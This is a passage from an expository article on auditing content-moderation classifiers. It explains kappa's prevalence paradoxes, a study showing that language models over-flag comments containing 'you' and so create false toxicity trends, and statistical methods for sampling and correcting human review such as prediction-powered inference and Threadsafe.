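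The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels at different rates, even if they agree equally often. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases and each says "yes" 60 times, kappa is 0.17. If they still agree on 60 cases but one says "yes" 60 times and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.26. A model that flags twice as many items as are flagged in the gold labels can therefore have a higher kappa than an equally accurate model that flags the right number.

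Prevalence alone can change kappa drastically. In the next table, the invented model's recall stays at 90.5 percent and its false-positive rate at 1 percent, and only the prevalence of violations varies.

| Violating posts | Agreement with gold labels | Cohen's kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.2% | 0.90 | 91% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.62 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.15 | 8% |

A platform that tests the same model on two samples with different mixes of posts can get very different kappa values. Comparing kappa across languages or policy rules is also risky, because violations are more common in some than in others.

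However, the low values reflect real errors and disagreement, not just a quirk of the formula. In the bottom row, more than nine out of ten flags are mistakes. In the table with a kappa of 0.32, at least one rater chose the less common answer in 20 cases, and both chose it in only 5. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for positive and negative decisions. The usual formula takes twice the number of cases where both raters chose an answer and divides it by the total number of times the two raters chose that answer. In that table, agreement is 91 percent on the common answer and 40 percent on the rare one.

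Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead because imbalance affects it less. This is a drawback for moderation. In one of their tables, the raters agree on 90 cases but never on the rarer answer, and the B-statistic is still 0.895. If the rarer answer were "violating", two annotators could score close to 0.9 without ever agreeing on a violation.

### One dataset, category by category

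*Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends kappa to more complex labeling schemes, recommends calculating and checking kappa for each category, because one category's contribution to the total can hide a paradox. A dataset of Punjabi song lyrics shows how much those values can differ. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), four native speakers independently labeled the same 158 song segments, each about 30 seconds long. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

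| Label | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Toxic or not | 0.65 |
| Profanity | 0.84 |
| Drug references | 0.75 |
| Misogyny | 0.67 |
| Violence | 0.64 |
| Gang references | 0.50 |
| Casteism | −0.002 |
| Religious content | cannot be calculated |

Agreement on "toxic or not" is respectable, but it hides the gap between profanity and gang references. Annotators can probably recognize most profanity from a single word, but recognizing a gang reference may require knowing who the singer means.

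The value for casteism gives almost no information about agreement, even though it looks like a complete breakdown. Four annotators made 632 decisions about casteism in the shared segments. The formula gives exactly this value, −0.0016 before rounding, if one of those decisions was "yes" and all the others were "no". Raw agreement would then be above 99 percent. For religious content, the ratings did not vary, so the value could not be calculated. Kaur and colleagues warn against reading that as disagreement, and they attribute the casteism result to how few examples the shared segments contained. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the annotators would recognize casteist lyrics in the same way, and the other 2,238 segments in the dataset had only one annotator each.

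Calculating kappa for each category would expose the failure in the 10,000-post example if the model's output included the rule it applied. Suppose it labels 10 of the 50 coded posts, and no other posts, as incitement. Its agreement with the gold labels on whether a post is incitement is 99.6 percent, but kappa is 0.33.

### The word "you" and a false trend

The pronoun study by Yue and Vance shows how errors concentrated in one kind of comment can reverse a conclusion. They took 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments collection, arranged in their original reply threads, and asked Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's language model, the same question the crowd raters had answered. The crowd's majority called 7.6 percent of the comments toxic, while Haiku called 22 percent toxic. Haiku's false positives rise with the number of second-person words in a comment, far more steeply than a single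 human rater's do.

Researchers use labels like these to study whether online discussions become more toxic as reply threads get deeper. On these news sites, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, according to the crowd's labels. According to Haiku's labels, it rises by 0.93 points per level, or 4.7 points by the fifth level.

Replies often address someone directly, especially deep in a thread. A second-person word appears in 23 percent of non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61 percent of non-toxic replies six or more levels down. Because Haiku is prone to flagging comments that contain "you", it flags comments more often at deeper levels.

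### Errors with and without a pattern

Yue and Vance separate two ways in which a labeler's errors can affect such a trend. Unstructured errors have nothing to do with where a comment stands in the conversation. If 10 percent of comments at some depth are toxic, the labeler flags that 10 percent at its usual recall and the other 90 percent at its usual false-positive rate. For any toxic share p, the flagged share is

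false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × p

When p, the share of toxic comments, changes from one depth to the next, the flagged share changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Haiku caught about 65 percent of the toxic comments and flagged about 19 percent of the others, so the multiplier is roughly 0.46. With unstructured errors alone, the crowd's downward trend of 0.12 points would have shrunk to about 0.06. Such errors can flatten a trend but can't reverse it if recall exceeds the false-positive rate.

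Structured errors depend on a comment's place in the conversation. Yue and Vance prove that the whole difference between the two trends splits exactly into three terms:

labeler's trend − gold trend = (recall − false-positive rate − 1) × gold trend + S_FP + S_TP

The first term is the shrinkage caused by unstructured errors. S_FP is the trend caused by the labeler flagging non-toxic comments more often at some depths than at others, and S_TP is the trend caused by it catching toxic comments more often at some depths than at others. For Haiku, S_FP accounts for 90 percent of the difference. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.02 points per level of depth, while a single rater's rose by 0.01.

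A small change in a labeler's error rate across thread depths can create a false trend. In Yue and Vance's illustration, 10 percent of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and a labeler catches 80 percent of them at each depth. It wrongly flags 5 percent of non-toxic comments at the start of a thread and one percentage point more at each deeper level. Its kappa is 0.58, close to that of the best model in Gerard and colleagues' comparison, yet its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant.

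The algebra holds for any comparison between groups of comments, so a moderation team can use its categories instead of reply depth. If a model's false positives are concentrated in news reports that quote slurs, the platform has a failure specific to that category, whereas evenly spread false positives would affect every category about equally.

A standard statistical correction makes Haiku's result worse. It divides the measured trend by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.46 for Haiku. This undoes the shrinkage in the trend but also magnifies the systematic error, so Haiku's false rise grows from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

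### Rewriting the pronouns

When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the rise in Haiku's false positives disappeared. This doesn't show that the pronoun caused the rise. People who write "you" may also be asking a question or disagreeing with someone, and Haiku might be reacting to that instead.

In a 5 percent sample of the articles, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their" in all 24,116 comments that had a second-person word, leaving the rest of each comment alone. Haiku then labeled the original and edited versions in one shuffled batch. The edit reduced the distortion in the trend by two-thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. When they compared only comments within the same thread, the edit removed all of the distortion. The effect grew with the number of words changed, up to three. Changing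 one word lowered Haiku's flag rate on non-toxic comments by 4.8 points, and changing three lowered it by 13.

The reverse edit had the opposite effect. Yue and Vance rewrote in the second person replies that contained "they" but no "you" and that hardly any rater had called toxic. For replies at least two levels deep, Haiku's flag rate rose from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. A mechanical swap can leave odd sentences, so they also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write natural paraphrases with the same tone. Haiku flagged 26.7 percent of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1 percent of those in the third person.

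When Haiku was also given the preceding comment, its distortion among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, and the pronoun explained less of it. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of the distortion. The rest came from something else in the exchange, which the study does not identify.

Yue and Vance found the bias in all seven language models they tested. Each model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none, even when it flagged only as many comments overall as the crowd did. Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, though not in conversations between people and chatbots. All the data are in English, and the only commercial models in the study are Anthropic's.

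### Whether the raters missed real toxicity

For some comments, it is unclear whether Haiku or the raters were right. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku did, but not when "they" replaced "you". Many moderators would agree with Haiku about the original. If crowd raters overlook insults aimed at other commenters, and such insults become more common deeper in a thread, the rising trend could be real and the gold labels wrong.

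Yue and Vance tested whether missing context or the majority rule could explain this. The original raters saw each comment alone and may not have known whom it addressed. Another research team had already collected new labels for 9,903 of the replies from people who could see the preceding comment, and those labels also fall slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level. Haiku's labels for the same replies, with the same context, rise by 1.92 points per level. The downward trend in the original raters' labels also held whether Yue and Vance required 30 percent or 80 percent of a comment's raters to call it toxic.

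Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, Haiku flagged 8 percent of those without a second-person word and 43 percent of those with four or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any kind of abuse that all the raters tend to miss would also be in this group.

Two human measures do rise with depth. Among comments that the majority called non-toxic, deeper ones were slightly more likely to have at least one rater say they attacked someone's identity, and slightly more likely to have been rejected by the news sites' own moderation. Both rises are at most a quarter as steep as Haiku's. The majority may therefore have missed toxicity in some individual comments. But to explain the trend, missed toxicity would have to grow by about a percentage point per level, and no human judgment that Yue and Vance could find rises at anything like that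 rate. The pronoun experiment also has a gap, because nobody rated the edited comments. Some edits may have made a comment actually milder, as the one about lead paint perhaps did.

### How much a kappa of 0.9 leaves open

Kappa and the number of flags determine how many false positives and misses there are, but not which comments they fall on. Yue and Vance calculated how far the trend could move if the same number of errors fell on different comments. A labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd calls toxic could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The true figure, by the crowd's labels, is a fall of 0.12.

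The invented moderation model also has a kappa of 0.90. It wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 permitted posts. Suppose 120 of those permitted posts are news reports that quote slurs. The model would remove one or two of these reports if its false positives were spread evenly across the permitted posts, but 90 if they were all news reports, and kappa would be the same in both cases.

These are worst cases, and the real models in the study did better. In six of the seven sets of comments, labelers with a higher kappa tended to distort the trend less, and none with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a trend. Haiku's kappa was only about 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater, so a routine check would have shown that something was wrong with its labels, although not what. Haiku is therefore not an example of high agreement hiding a large bias. The closest example in the study is Detoxify on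 Wikipedia talk pages, where its kappa was 0.91. According to the human labels, toxicity there rises by 7.27 points per level within threads, and Detoxify understated the rise by 0.54 points. That error is larger than chance would explain, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone.

Kappa was least useful for choosing between similar candidates, which is what many teams use it for. Of the seven language models that flagged at the crowd's rate, Sonnet had the highest kappa (0.33) and the largest distortion. Yue and Vance also compared four prompts for Haiku. The prompt that agreed best with the gold labels raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false trend steeper by 0.29 points per level.

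### What agreement statistics are good for

Low agreement among annotators is a useful warning about the guidelines. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) argues that when trained local annotators can't agree whether a passage is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, the most likely explanation is that the categories don't match a distinction those annotators share. In one of its examples, a set of Swahili political posts, kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.55 over successive rounds of annotation. That rise shows that the annotators came to agree more with each other, but it doesn't show that they were applying the policy as intended.

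Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, found an unclear question of this kind while checking how a language model had coded Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers reviewed its answers on six features. At least 80 percent of the answers were correct on five of the features, but only 67 percent were correct on the sixth, who was using the AI tool. The two researchers also agreed with each other least often on that feature, because many posts were too vague to settle it. Besides unclear wording, Harvey and colleagues list carelessness, items that nobody could label from the information given, and legitimate differences of judgment as possible causes of low agreement. These causes need different remedies.

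Kappa is also good for detecting a model that flags almost everything. In the comparison by Gerard and colleagues, the smallest model had a recall of 98 percent and an F1 of 0.60, which might seem merely mediocre, but its kappa was 0.01. About 44 percent of the test items were positive, so flagging every item would have given an F1 of about 0.61.

The most useful comparison for finding category failures is within one category. Yue and Vance point out that checking agreement separately at each reply depth would have established the trend, and their sampling method, Threadsafe, builds on that idea. The category has to include both violating and permitted posts. In the example, the gold label for all 50 coded posts is "violating", so kappa would be 0 whether the model caught 20 percent of them or 90 percent. The category also needs enough posts of each kind, or the result will be as uninformative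 as the figure for casteism.

For quoted slurs, a platform could have two annotators label all 200 posts from the structured review outlined earlier, provided the posts include both attacks and reporting. It could then compare the kappa between the annotators with the kappa between the model and the annotators. Because the posts are the same, prevalence affects both figures similarly. If the annotators' labels match but the model's differ, the model is the first thing to investigate. If the annotators disagree with each other, the rule about quotation probably needs rewriting before anyone can use it to judge the model. If all the labels match, they may all be wrong in the same way, so someone who knows what the policy is meant to allow still has to read the posts.

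## Choosing which decisions people review

A simple text search can find quoted slurs but not coded incitement. Several of the rules platforms routinely use to choose posts for review will never select a missed threat.

### What each source of cases contains

In the 10,000-post test set, the model misses 40 of the 50 posts with coded incitement. Because the model did not flag those 40, the queue of 995 flagged posts contains only the 10 it caught. Reviewers who read the whole queue would conclude that the model is always right about coded incitement.

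Appeals against removals have the same blind spot, since nobody asks a platform to restore a post that is still up.

User reports can identify threats among the 9,005 posts that the model let through, but only if a reader sees the threat, understands it and objects to it. With coded incitement, the people who understand the wording may be the ones who agree with it, while everyone else scrolls past. People also report posts they just dislike, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many threats the model missed.

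| Source of cases | What reviewers can find | What they can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | Permitted posts that the model flagged | Any miss |
| Appeals against removals | Wrong removals that someone contested | Any miss, and wrong removals that nobody contested |
| User reports | Misses that a reader noticed and objected to | Misses that readers overlook or approve of |
| Uncertain scores | Errors of both kinds near the middle of the scale | Errors with scores near 0 or 1 |
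| Disagreement between models | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
| Random sample of all decisions | Every kind of error, at roughly its true rate | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Sample stratified by category or score | Every kind of error, with extra cases from chosen groups | Errors in any group with no chance of selection |

Disagreements between models are easy to collect and often informative. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over 1.5 million messages that people had sent to chatbots. One was a list of text patterns for insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules. The other used the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's moderation model. The pattern list flagged 31,755 messages and the moderation model flagged 16,484, but only 3,240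 messages were flagged by both (Cohen's kappa = 0.12).

The messages that only one detector flagged explained the gap. Attempts to override the rules contain nothing toxic, so the moderation model passed them. It flagged many requests for racist jokes, which are toxic but not aimed at the chatbot. Of the messages that only the moderation model flagged, 8 percent were hostile to the chatbot itself, compared with 35 percent of those that both detectors flagged. (These labels come mostly from another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a human check on a small part.)

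Zeng and colleagues also looked at 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that at least one of them should have caught. The sample is too small for a useful estimate of the rate (the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 31 percent), but it shows that two very different detectors can miss the same case. Two moderation models trained on similar examples would probably share more of their misses, likely including coded incitement.

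### Uncertain scores

Many systems send reviewers the posts whose scores are close to the middle of the scale. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this rule against the common practice of reviewing the highest toxicity scores first. They ranked comments by

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's estimated probability that a comment is toxic. The value is highest, 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it falls towards 0 at both ends.

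They trained the models on comments from Wikipedia talk pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. In each test, a simulated moderator reviewed between 0.1 and 20 percent of the comments. The researchers measured review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model had got wrong. It determines how much accuracy the review adds:

combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

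Sending moderators the most uncertain comments improved the combined system at every level of review, and on the Wikipedia comments it helped more than any change to the model. Kivlichan and colleagues report that it raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The highest-scoring comments are mostly real violations, so a moderator who reads them usually just confirms the model's prediction. The efficiency advantage disappeared when moderators could review a large share of the comments, but the combined system still ranked comments better under the uncertainty rule.

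This is good evidence about how to use a fixed amount of moderator time on individual decisions, although the simulated moderator was always right. It is weaker evidence about how to find categories of post that the model handles badly. Suppose reviewers check the 200 most uncertain posts in the 10,000-post example and 30 percent of them are errors. Correcting those 60 errors raises combined accuracy from 98.15 to 98.75 percent, even if none of the 60 posts are coded incitement.

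Posts that a model misclassifies with confidence may never reach a reviewer. A coded threat with a score of 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.0475, so a team that reviews the most uncertain posts first would have to read every post with a score between 0.05 and 0.95 before reaching it. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that models can pick up on surface cues and confidently misclassify reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and counter-speech, which responds to abuse. Their attempt to reduce this bias with a different training objective made the uncertainty estimates worse.

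### Confident errors

Researchers call these cases "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines a known unknown as an error with a low confidence score and an unknown unknown as an error with a high one. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) uses cat photos to illustrate the usual arrangement, in which a person checks a photo only if the model is unsure.

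Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the cause with a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separates the two groups perfectly, so the model can learn to rely on it and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Similarly, if all the incitement in a moderation model's training data contained openly violent words, the model might learn to rely on those words and give coded threats, which lack them, scores near 0.

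Lakkaraju and colleagues search for such errors in two stages. First, software takes the items that the model confidently assigned to one class, which for missed incitement would be the posts it confidently passed. It sorts them into groups with similar features and confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. In the second stage, a person labels one item from each group. The program then selects each further group to sample, favoring groups where people have found more errors and groups they have explored less. It gives older results less weight because a group has fewer errors left after people have found some.

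The method assumes that errors cluster, as the white dogs do, and that the available features can describe the cluster. If a phrase can be recognized as a threat only from the author's history, and the software has only the text, the search does no better than picking posts at random. The experiments covered sentiment, subjectivity and images, not moderation. The count of errors from such a search doesn't measure the model's overall error rate, because the program keeps picking posts from groups where errors are common.

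People can also search for a model's failures themselves. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find cases that a model gets confidently wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* approximates the model's confident predictions with readable rules, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to find cases where the rule fails. In moderation, workers could use their knowledge of a community's slang, which may be missing from the training data. These searches produce examples of failures, but the platform would still need a sample to estimate how common they are.

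### How many random decisions are enough

A random sample of all decisions doesn't depend on scores, complaints or anyone's suspicions. Its weakness is size. Missed coded incitement accounts for 40 of the 10,000 decisions, or 0.4 percent. The chance that n random decisions include none of these errors is 0.996ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, that has to be no more than 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.996 = 747.4, so 748 decisions

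On average, a sample of that size contains three missed coded threats, about seven wrongly flagged permitted posts, three missed spam posts and one missed harassment post. A reviewer might recognize three coded threats as a pattern, or might record them as unrelated mistakes. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least five missed coded threats, the team needs about 2,300 decisions. Leaving out flagged posts reduces the 748-decision sample only slightly, to 673.

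Failures can be much rarer in live traffic. If coded incitement makes up one post in 10,000 and the model misses 80 percent of it, the team has to review about 37,400 random decisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

Measuring recall takes more than one example. If 0.5 percent of posts belong to a category, reviewers have to read an average of 100 / 0.005 = 20,000 random posts to find 100 that do, and about 23,400 to be 95 percent sure of finding 100. If the model caught 20 of the 100, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its recall would be 13 to 29 percent. That is precise enough to establish a failure, but most platforms would be reluctant to review 20,000 posts to measure one category in one language.

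### Oversampling and weights

The team can reduce the amount of labeling by sampling more heavily from posts likely to belong to the category. Suppose people who follow the groups concerned compile a list of suspicious phrases, and 400 of the 10,000 posts contain one. Those 400 posts include 30 of the 40 missed threats, and the other 9,600 include the remaining 10. Reviewers label half of the 400 and one in ten of the rest, for a total of 1,160 posts.

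| | Posts | Chance of selection | Posts labeled | Missed threats found, on average | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed phrase | 400 | 1 in 2 | 200 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Other posts | 9,600 | 1 in 10 | 960 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,160 | 16 | | 40 |

Sixteen errors in 1,160 posts is 1.4 percent, more than three times the true rate, because the team looked where errors were likely. To correct for this, it weights each error by one divided by the post's chance of selection, so an error among the listed posts counts as two and an error elsewhere counts as ten. The weighted total is 40 errors in 10,000 posts, or 0.4 percent. The estimate varies from sample to sample but is right on average, however well or badly the list predicts errors.

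A simple random sample would need about 2,500 posts to be equally precise. In a simple random sample of 1,160 posts, reviewers would find four or five missed threats instead of 16. This saving requires a reasonably good list. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten threats without a listed phrase. About a third of the time, reviewers will find none of them, and if they find two, the estimate will count those as twenty.

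Every post needs some chance of selection. If the team had sampled only posts with a listed phrase, the estimate would have been 30, and weighting could not have recovered the ten threats outside the list. Similarly, a team that stratifies by score can take more posts from the middle of the scale as long as it also takes some from the band near 0, where the model's confident misses are.

Zeng and colleagues used weights of this kind in their audit. They sampled up to 80 flagged messages from each of eight categories in the pattern list, regardless of category size. Precision ranged from 1 percent for identity hate to 82 percent for attempts to override the chatbot's rules. Overall precision was 37.6 percent when they pooled the samples and 39.5 percent when they weighted each category by its number of flags. The two figures are close only because the high-precision and low-precision categories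 happened to balance.

Yue and Vance, whose sampling method appears below, point out that oversampling the comments most likely to be toxic also exposes annotators to more abuse.

### Correcting predictions with human labels

A platform has the model's output for every post and human labels for only a few. The model's count of violations is precise but may be wrong, while an estimate from the labels alone is right on average but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them:

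estimate = average prediction over all posts − average of (prediction − human label) in the labeled sample

The second term measures the model's bias, and subtracting it corrects the first. The labeled posts must be a random sample from the same traffic, but the model can be anything. The 95 percent interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − label) / n + variance of predictions / N)

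where n is the number of labeled posts and N the number of posts with predictions only. N is usually huge, so the width depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary.

Suppose the platform runs the invented model on a million new posts with the same mix as before, and it flags 9.95 percent. Reviewers label 2,000 further posts at random and find 18 wrong flags and 19 misses. Prediction minus label averages −1 / 2,000, or −0.05 percentage points, so the corrected share of violating posts is 10.0 percent, plus or minus 0.6 points. With the 2,000 labels alone, the interval would be plus or minus 1.3 points, and the platform would need about 9,600 labels to match the precision of the combined estimate.

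Coded incitement benefits much less. Suppose the model also outputs the rule it applied, and it marks 0.1 percent of posts as incitement when the true share is 0.5 percent. Reviewers would find about eight misses in the 2,000 posts, and the correction would bring the estimate to 0.5 percent. But the interval would be plus or minus 0.28 points, compared with 0.31 from the labels alone. A model that misses most of a category adds little to the measurement, so the estimate still depends mainly on reviewers' labels.

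Bad predictions can widen the confidence interval. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a number, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. The method picks λ from the data and moves towards using the labels alone when the predictions are poor.

### Letting the scores choose the sample

Basic prediction-powered inference uses scores to correct the estimate, but not to choose the posts. Design-based supervised learning allows both. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, require only that the researcher knows each document's chance of selection and that no chance is zero. The procedure has four steps:

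1. Split the documents at random into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the human-labeled documents in the other parts. It predicts the human label from the original model's output and whatever else is known about the document.
3. Replace each prediction with a corrected value. An unlabeled document keeps its prediction. A labeled one gets its prediction plus (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.
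4. Average the corrected values, or use them in a regression, for example to compare groups.

Suppose a coded threat has a predicted violation probability of 0.05 and a one-in-ten chance of selection. If it is selected and reviewers label it a violation, its corrected value is 0.05 + 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.55. If it isn't selected, the value stays at 0.05. Over many possible samples, the average is 0.1 × 9.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 1, which is the correct label. So a confident error doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the estimate noisier because one post occasionally counts for almost ten.

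Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating how common each label was in existing datasets, using 100 human labels and the output of an older language model, Flan-UL2. On a toxicity dataset, estimates from the model's uncorrected labels were off by 35 percentage points, and their 95 percent intervals never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it 94.8 percent of the time. But the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 points from the human labels alone, because the model was right on only 57 percent of the texts. On a misinformation dataset, where it was right on 78 percent, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points. More accurate labels still need correction. In a simulated regression with labels that were 90 percent accurate, the uncorrected 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

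### Threadsafe

Yue and Vance developed Threadsafe to measure trends in online conversations after they found that language models mistake the word "you" for toxicity. It combines the same correction with a more deliberate choice of which comments to label:

1. Score every comment with the model under audit and with a few cheap classifiers.
2. Spend a tenth of the labeling budget on a first sample that covers all score levels and reply depths.
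3. Fit a working model that predicts the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation.
4. Buy the remaining labels in four waves, refitting the working model before each one. A comment's chance of selection grows with its influence on the trend and with the uncertainty of its predicted label.
5. Add up the predictions for all comments and correct them with the human labels, each weighted by one over the comment's chance of selection.

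If two comments have equal influence, their chances of selection are roughly proportional to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of toxicity. A comment at 5 percent is therefore selected a little under half as often as one at 50 percent, whereas a reviewer working through Kivlichan's ranking might never reach the 5 percent comment. To guard against a working model that is confident and wrong, Threadsafe pulls the model's predictions towards 50 percent when there are few labels to learn from, and draws at least a tenth of each wave purely at random.

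Because each decision's chance of being selected for review is known, the estimate of a trend is right on average whatever the audited model does. Yue and Vance prove that this holds even when the model's scores are chosen, with access to the human labels, to mislead the audit. Such scores can still waste labels and widen the interval.

They tested the method on seven sets of comments that people had already labeled in full. A program hid the labels, revealed those that each method selected and checked whether the resulting interval contained the true value. It ran 500 audits for each method and budget on 55 combinations of labeler and comment set. In the table, "active inference" is another method that samples by uncertainty, mixed half and half with random sampling.

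| Method | Average coverage with 250 labels | Lowest coverage with 250 labels | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | – |
| Active inference | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Random sample, labels only | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |

Coverage is the share of audits in which a 95 percent interval contained the true value. The widths are for trends in toxicity, with 1,000 to 8,000 labels. In this test, design-based supervised learning used the same working model as Threadsafe but sampled comments at random, so the difference in width comes from how the comments were chosen. The low figures for PPI++ come mostly from trends in which a few comments in small threads carry great weight, because a small random sample rarely includes them.

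On the news comments, 1,000 labels gave a typical interval of plus or minus 0.54 points per reply level. That was enough to reject Claude Haiku's false rise of 0.93 points, but even 8,000 labels were too few to distinguish the true decline of 0.12 points from no trend. Yue and Vance also tried the common shortcut of adjusting the model's scores using a random sample and then trusting the adjusted scores everywhere. The resulting intervals contained the true value in 21 percent of audits with 250 labels and in only 5 percent with 8,000, because more labels just narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

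### What the simulations leave untested

Threadsafe can be used to estimate a moderation model's recall on coded incitement, because it can estimate both the number of cases the model catches and the total number of cases. But Yue and Vance didn't test recall by category. In their closest test, they estimated the overall share of toxic comments from labels chosen for other purposes, and coverage stayed close to 95 percent.

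Violations were also far more common in their data, at 7.5 to 43 percent of comments, compared with 0.5 percent for coded incitement in the invented test set. With so few violations, an interval can fail even if the estimate is right on average. The comments were all in English and came from fixed collections, whereas a platform's traffic changes during an audit. The researchers had also used some of these collections to choose the method's settings.

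The tests also simplified labeling by having a program look up the labels, which a real audit has to get from people. In one set of tests, Yue and Vance drew a new judgment from a comment's original raters each time. The intervals were 1.53 times as wide as with fixed labels when each label came from a single rater, and 1.16 times as wide when it came from a majority of three. These results account for disagreement among raters, but not for mistakes they share. If all the reviewers read a coded threat as harmless, Threadsafe will correct the model's predictions towards their mistake.

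The sampling method can only target failures that its inputs give some sign of. If the audited model and the lightweight classifiers all give coded threats the same low scores as ordinary chat, the sampling method won't favor those threats, and the team will again have to read thousands of posts to find each one. A phrase list, a cluster of user reports or a few examples from someone who knows the slang can change that, as long as the team uses them to make some posts more likely to be selected and still gives every other post a chance.

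## How reviewers identify and confirm a systematic failure

A well-drawn sample gives reviewers enough posts from a suspect category to study. To find out why the model gets those posts wrong, they have to read them, sort the errors and check that their explanation also holds for posts they haven't seen yet.

### The steps of a structured review

The order of the steps matters:

1. The reviewer reads the post and decides whether it breaks the policy. The model's score and decision stay hidden.
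2. The reviewer names the rule that applies, such as the ban on slurs used to attack people, and any exception, such as quotation in news coverage.
3. The reviewer records the evidence. For the newspaper's court report, this would be the quotation marks, the words "the defendant shouted" and the fact that a newspaper posted it.
4. The reviewer now sees the model's decision and score, and the gold label if the post has one, and compares them with the written judgment.
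5. For each mismatch, the reviewer picks a cause from a fixed list.
6. The team groups errors that have the same cause and similar evidence.
7. The team turns a group into a hypothesis that could prove false. It states which posts the model gets wrong, how often, and why.
8. The team tests the hypothesis on fresh posts and on matched edits, which are copies of a post that differ from it in one respect.

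Reviewers need to write down their own judgment before they see the model's answer, because a reviewer who starts from that answer can usually find a reason to agree with it.

Testing a suspected pattern on new posts guards against coincidence. Suppose a team checks whether a model's errors are linked to any of 40 independent features, such as length, emoji or time of posting, and none of them is. At the usual 5 percent significance level, there is still an 87 percent chance that at least one feature will appear linked to the errors.

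### Assigning a cause

The same wrong decision can have several possible causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | What reviewers might see in a report that quotes a slur | How they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model misreading | A score of 0.97, although the text makes the quotation plain | Change the quotation and see whether the score changes |
| Threshold | A score of 0.91, just over the line for removal, while real attacks score higher | Compare the scores of permitted and violating posts |
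| Unclear policy | Two careful reviewers disagree, and each can cite the rule | Ask the people who wrote the policy to decide |
| Wrong gold label | The model leaves the report alone, but the gold label is "violating" | Have new reviewers label it with the written rule in front of them |
| Faulty software | The model received only the first part of the article | Inspect the text that the model actually received |

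Wrong labels in the training data can cause misreadings, so reviewers who find many misreadings should also check some of those labels.

Pinterest has automated this step for items that its model wrongly passes. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores images and their accompanying text after simpler filters have handled the easy cases. The model is used to detect a kind of low-quality content that the paper doesn't specify. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and people review the rest. People also check a sample of the passed items, and Pinterest uses each item's recorded chance of selection to weight the misses. In operation, the model passed 42 percent of the items it scored and missed an estimated 13 percent of the low-quality ones.

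An automated module then assigns each miss in the audit to a cause, such as score calibration error, model perception error or policy ambiguity. These correspond roughly to a threshold problem, a misreading and an unclear policy. The module doesn't change any decisions, but is meant to help staff decide whether to adjust the threshold, improve the model, change the training examples or clarify the policy. Gao and colleagues don't report how many misses had each cause or how often people agreed with the module. The paper is evidence that a large platform finds it useful to assign causes to misses, but it doesn't show that software can do this accurately.

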